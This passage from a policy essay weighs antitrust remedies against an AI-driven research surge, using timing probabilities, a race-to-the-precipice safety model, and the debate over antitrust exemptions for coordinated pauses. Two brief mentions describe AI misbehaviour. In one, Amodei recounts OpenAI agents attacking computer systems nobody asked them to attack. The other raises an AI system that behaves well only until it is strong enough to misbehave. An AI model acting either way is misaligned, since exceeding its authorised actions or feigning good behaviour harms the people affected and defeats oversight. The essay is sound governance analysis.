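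An interim order is unlikely to split a company, because a split is hard to reverse if the company later wins. But an order could stop a cloud provider from cutting off a rival lab's access to chips within weeks. Of these routes, an interim order is the only one fast enough to start and finish during a surge that lasts a few months. The regulator would have to know about the cutoff and have its evidence ready almost as soon as it happened.

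### Where AI investigations stood in December 2026

No enforcer has yet sued to separate AI models from cloud computing. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) surveys the inquiries under way at the start of December, and none concerns that separation. The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which now also competes in data-centre chips, unfairly uses its control of essential processor designs. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models, would lock up an important distribution channel or tie the platform's developers to Nvidia's chips.

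Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has raised the possibility of a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products. If an agency began investigating this now, and the investigation took as long as the one into Google search, the agency would not sue until early 2028.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face purchase is the one in which regulators could act soonest, because they may still be able to block the deal or attach conditions. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the platform open to competing chips and clouds, and ten civil society groups have asked for a full investigation. But the European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's review of its earlier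 purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, which was also below that threshold. The European Court of Justice will rule on the challenge on 16 December, almost two years after the Run:ai deal closed.

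## Choosing remedies without knowing the speed

As of December 2026, nobody knows whether a software surge is one year away or twenty. A government that wants to keep power from concentrating still has to decide which remedies to start now, even though some of them will not be finished until after the surge has begun.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance a surge begins within three years, a 30% chance it begins in three to eight years, and a 30% chance it begins later. The government can pass a separation statute that takes three years to change the market, or file a lawsuit that takes eight, including the time rivals need to gain customers and chips after a breakup.

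| When the surge begins | Probability | Statute (3 years) | Lawsuit (8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 40% | Too late | Too late |
| In 3 to 8 years | 30% | In time | Too late |
| After 8 years | 30% | In time | In time |
| Chance of being in time | | 60% | 30% |

If the middle 30% is spread evenly over its five years, each year that Congress waits lowers the statute's chance of mattering by six percentage points. If rivals need two more years after the split to get chips running, the statute takes five years to have an effect, and its chance falls to 48%.

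The table assumes that the leader's advantage becomes too large to undo almost as soon as the surge begins. If that took two years instead, the statute would be in time in about 87% of cases and the lawsuit in 42%.

A remedy that arrives in time matters only if separation helps once a surge starts. Separation helps only if the split has moved chips to rivals and research speed depends heavily on chips. If each of these has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that separation helps, h, is 25%. The statute then has a 15% chance of changing who ends up with power, and the lawsuit has a 7.5% chance. If the former in-house lab keeps its chips on a long lease, h is close to zero and the timing hardly matters.

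The example so far assumes that the government gets the remedy it asks for. The statute is twice as likely as the lawsuit to be in time, so it is still the better choice if its chance of passing is more than half the lawsuit's chance of ending in a breakup. Recent history suggests that both chances are low, since House leaders never brought the 2021 platform bill to a floor vote and judges have refused every recent request for a breakup.

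A measure that takes six months is much more likely than separation to be in place before the surge. If the 40% chance of a surge within three years is spread evenly over that period, the measure would be ready in time in about 93% of cases. It would then be worth slightly more than separation even if it were only two-thirds as useful during a surge. A government can pursue both, unless they compete for the same votes in Congress.

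Separation could also make a surge more dangerous. If timely separation improved the outcome in 25% of surges and worsened it in 10%, the statute's net benefit would fall from 15 to 9 percentage points. If separation did more harm than good, the faster remedy would be worse than the slower one.

### Working on the scenarios where effort counts most

One way to handle this uncertainty is to plan for the scenario in which extra effort would make the most difference, even if another scenario is more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) make this argument about AI safety research in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*. They expect a slow takeoff to alarm the public, which could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Researchers would also know by then what kind of AI they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff, the world would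 rely mostly on work done beforehand, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend directing research towards fast takeoffs.

Suppose a slow takeoff is four times as likely as a fast one but attracts a hundred times as much work. If every doubling of the total work brings the same benefit, one more hour is worth a hundredth as much in the slow case as in the fast one. In expectation, an hour spent preparing for the fast case is then worth 25 times as much as an hour spent preparing for the slow one.

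The argument for focusing on fast takeoffs assumes that early work can have some effect in them. A commenter asked Cotton-Barratt and Ord whether their conclusion would change with the difficulty of the problem, and they replied that it should, but only modestly. For a breakup it changes drastically, because if the surge comes in two years, extra effort on a statute that takes three years achieves nothing, however few people are working on it. The reasoning that leads safety researchers to focus on fast takeoffs therefore implies that supporters of separation should focus on late or slow ones. People who worry most about a surge in the next three years should work on measures that take months.

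Breakups would also face more opposition than safety research. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to bring more people to help with safety research, and few people would lobby against safety research itself. A slow takeoff would also bring support for separation, but the companies facing separation would have more money to fight it. Early work on a separation law may therefore be valuable even if many people would work on it later.

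Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their argument to direct research. They think it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may affect how fast takeoff is. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain. Such an AI would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff, but it might also have difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

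Governments can make the same mistake in competition policy. A government convinced that a surge is two years away might merge its labs to win the race, and so bring the surge forward. A government that also considers slower scenarios has a reason to delay the surge. In the example above, delaying every surge by one year would raise the statute's chance of being in time from 60% to about 73%. That is more than twice the gain from Congress acting a year sooner in the middle period.

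### Whether evenly matched labs race harder

Separation is supposed to give rivals a fairer share of chips, which would narrow the gap between the leading labs. That could make each lab more willing to cut corners and less able to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability equal to its own s. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, meaning how much they mind losing. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0.

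Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It then wins safely with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore can't be more careful than Δ/e without losing the race. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least as large as e.

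| Leader's advantage Δ | Disaster risk if losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Disaster risk if losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

The risk can also rise with the number of teams. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67% to 83%. The effect is strongest when taking risks matters more than skill (a small μ). *Racing to the precipice* also reports in its abstract that the danger grows when teams know more about each other, and describes this result as surprising.

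Separation would reduce Δ without adding teams. In the earlier illustration with 120 units of compute, the leader had twice as many chips as its rivals before separation and the same number after. So if the model's assumptions hold, there is reason to worry about separation.

The most important assumption is that the first team to finish wins everything that matters. This fits a short surge much better than a slow takeoff, in which second place may still be a good business and e is small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. In its model, a large enough prize for finishing first makes players race however bad the possible catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hit a player even if a rival caused it, so staying out of the race offers little protection.

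The model of Armstrong and colleagues also has each team choose its safety level once, without being able to respond to the others, and includes no agreements or regulators. If the law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20% however close the race was. Another possibility is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extreme profits.

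Governments may also be able to choose not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by speeding up, no matter what the other does. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, and that the added danger makes racing a poor choice even for a country that cares only about itself.

People who worry about concentrated power raise a different objection, that the model counts a safe victory as a success and ignores what the winner does next. A lab with a huge lead has time to be careful, but it may also be the only one with the abilities that Forethought fears an executive could use in a coup. For people outside the labs, the top row of the table replaces one danger with another. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't decide whether several powerful developers would be better overall, but they note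 that having several would preserve the existing balance of power for longer. Having several would also reduce the danger from a single AI system that behaved well only until it was strong enough to misbehave.

A comfortable leader also might not use its lead to improve safety. In the model it does, because extra speed brings no further reward, but a real company earns more by moving faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but points out that this concern did not stop Anthropic, then the leader, from going ahead with its stock-market listing.

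Karpf's point weakens the case for leaving a leader alone, and a legal safety minimum makes the objection to separating labs weaker. That objection is still strong when the labs have no safety rules, especially if a surge is close.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

A lab that is a year ahead can pause for several months and keep its lead. When labs are evenly matched, one that pauses alone falls behind, so they have to agree to slow down together, and American antitrust law may forbid the agreement.

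*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause is legally risky. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output, which a joint pause closely resembles. Labs that each decided independently to pause would run little risk. If each lab signed a separate contract with a common auditor that could trigger pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a formal pact, but still open to legal challenge. Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also prove that the labs had made an agreement.

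Felstead doubts that courts would accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. A losing lab could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to. Felstead argued in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of liability may deter even clearly useful cooperation such as joint testing.

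By late June 2026 Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside every lab, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then coordinating with governments such as China's.

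Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

The requests to Washington for antitrust exemptions varied in scope. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them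 slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", a business term for protecting an established company from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had made the same criticism in September, calling it a personal opinion. He argued that companies asking for new regulations are asking for barriers to entry, and that if they also want an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

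A post defending Anthropic's position, which The Code archived, answers that the company's preferred plan would slow only the very best models and leave those catching up alone. If so, the plan would shrink the leader's advantage. A rival moving at full speed would erase a four-month lead in eight months if the leader were held to half its normal pace. The plan could still become a moat if the companies that benefit get to define the frontier or write rules that smaller developers must also follow.

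Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They would instead structure safety talks between the companies "until real leadership arrives in Washington". According to Felstead's analysis, talks without an exemption could safely cover a good deal of testing and research, but a binding limit on every company's pace would remain the riskiest thing to agree on.

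Antitrust lawyers seem to prefer something close to this. Bologa reports that most of the experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can, for example, issue a business review letter on whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

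A slowdown imposed by law would avoid most of the dispute because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a statute requiring them to stop at certain capability levels are not conspiring with each other. Such a statute would also fit with separation, since labs could compete for chips and customers under the same limit. An exemption fits less well, because the labs would be managing their rivalry together while separation was meant to strengthen it.

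The White House has chosen voluntary promises. In September six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these three commitments limits how fast a company develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, though the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

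### Measures that could act within months

A government that expects a surge to come too soon for any breakup can consider three kinds of measures. All would work far better if Congress acted before the surge.

| Measure | How fast it could act | What exists in December 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on how much AI is speeding up research | Weeks, once a duty exists | METR's voluntary assessment of Anthropic, and state transparency laws | A duty on every leading lab to report research speed |
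| Powers that switch on at a trigger | Weeks after the trigger | Proposals | A statute, and a trigger that regulators can measure |
| Emergency orders | Days to weeks | Export controls and interim antitrust orders | Clear authority over chip access and internal research |

#### Reporting

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws of this kind require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. That is different from disclosing how much AI is speeding up a lab's own research, which is what a regulator would most need to know before a surge. For Anthropic, outsiders know this only through METR's assessment, which Anthropic heavily redacted.

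In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Evaluators invited by a lab could lose their access, and if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them did, many would end up applying for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. After Karpf wrote, METR's November assessment disagreed with Anthropic's own risk report, which shows that evaluators of this kind can produce unwelcome findings. But METR had no way to publish what Anthropic wanted to withhold.

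The race model gives some reason for caution about who receives the reports. If labs race harder when they know more about each other, publishing each lab's research speed every month could make a close race worse. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this, but outsiders would then have to rely on the regulator.

Reporting duties can start quickly. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to order reports on the training and testing of the largest models, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, though a duty set by statute would have been harder to remove.

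#### Powers with triggers

Congress could pass remedies now that take effect only if a surge seems to be starting. For example, a law could require every lab to report its research speed. Once any lab exceeded a set speed, a regulator could limit that lab's share of the available chips or make cloud companies serve its rivals on equal terms. The slow step, persuading Congress, would then happen before the surge. Companies that doubt a surge will ever come might also oppose such a law less strongly than an immediate breakup.

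Amodei's June proposal includes part of this. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers, one of which is automated research that could speed up the other three, and the government could block a model's release. But a lab can use a model for its own research without releasing it, so the power to block releases would not cover the start of a surge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, goes further. Its outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These remain principles for a bill, and Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act.

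The other difficulty is choosing the trigger. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much with METR's assumptions that a trigger set at twice the old pace could go off by mistake or too late. Going off late would be worse, because a few months of unnecessary closer supervision could be undone, while RAND's simulations suggest that even strong intervention rarely stops a self-reinforcing lead once it is large. That favours a low trigger for reporting and equal access to chips, and a higher one for anything that stops research.

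#### Emergency orders

Governments can act fast when the law already lets them, as in the Commerce Department's order on foreign access to Anthropic's models and Italy's order on WhatsApp. But an order that takes a model away from foreign users doesn't help domestic rivals get chips, and it may widen the leader's advantage over foreign rivals. An interim antitrust order requires evidence that a company is probably breaking competition law, and a lab that pulled ahead through its own research might not be breaking it.

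A president could try to go further without a statute. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure in less than eight weeks, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power. Eight weeks is a long time in a surge, so an unlawful order might have an effect before a court stopped it, whether it restrained the leading company or favoured it. The president would choose between the two, and in *AI 2027* the White House sides with the leader.
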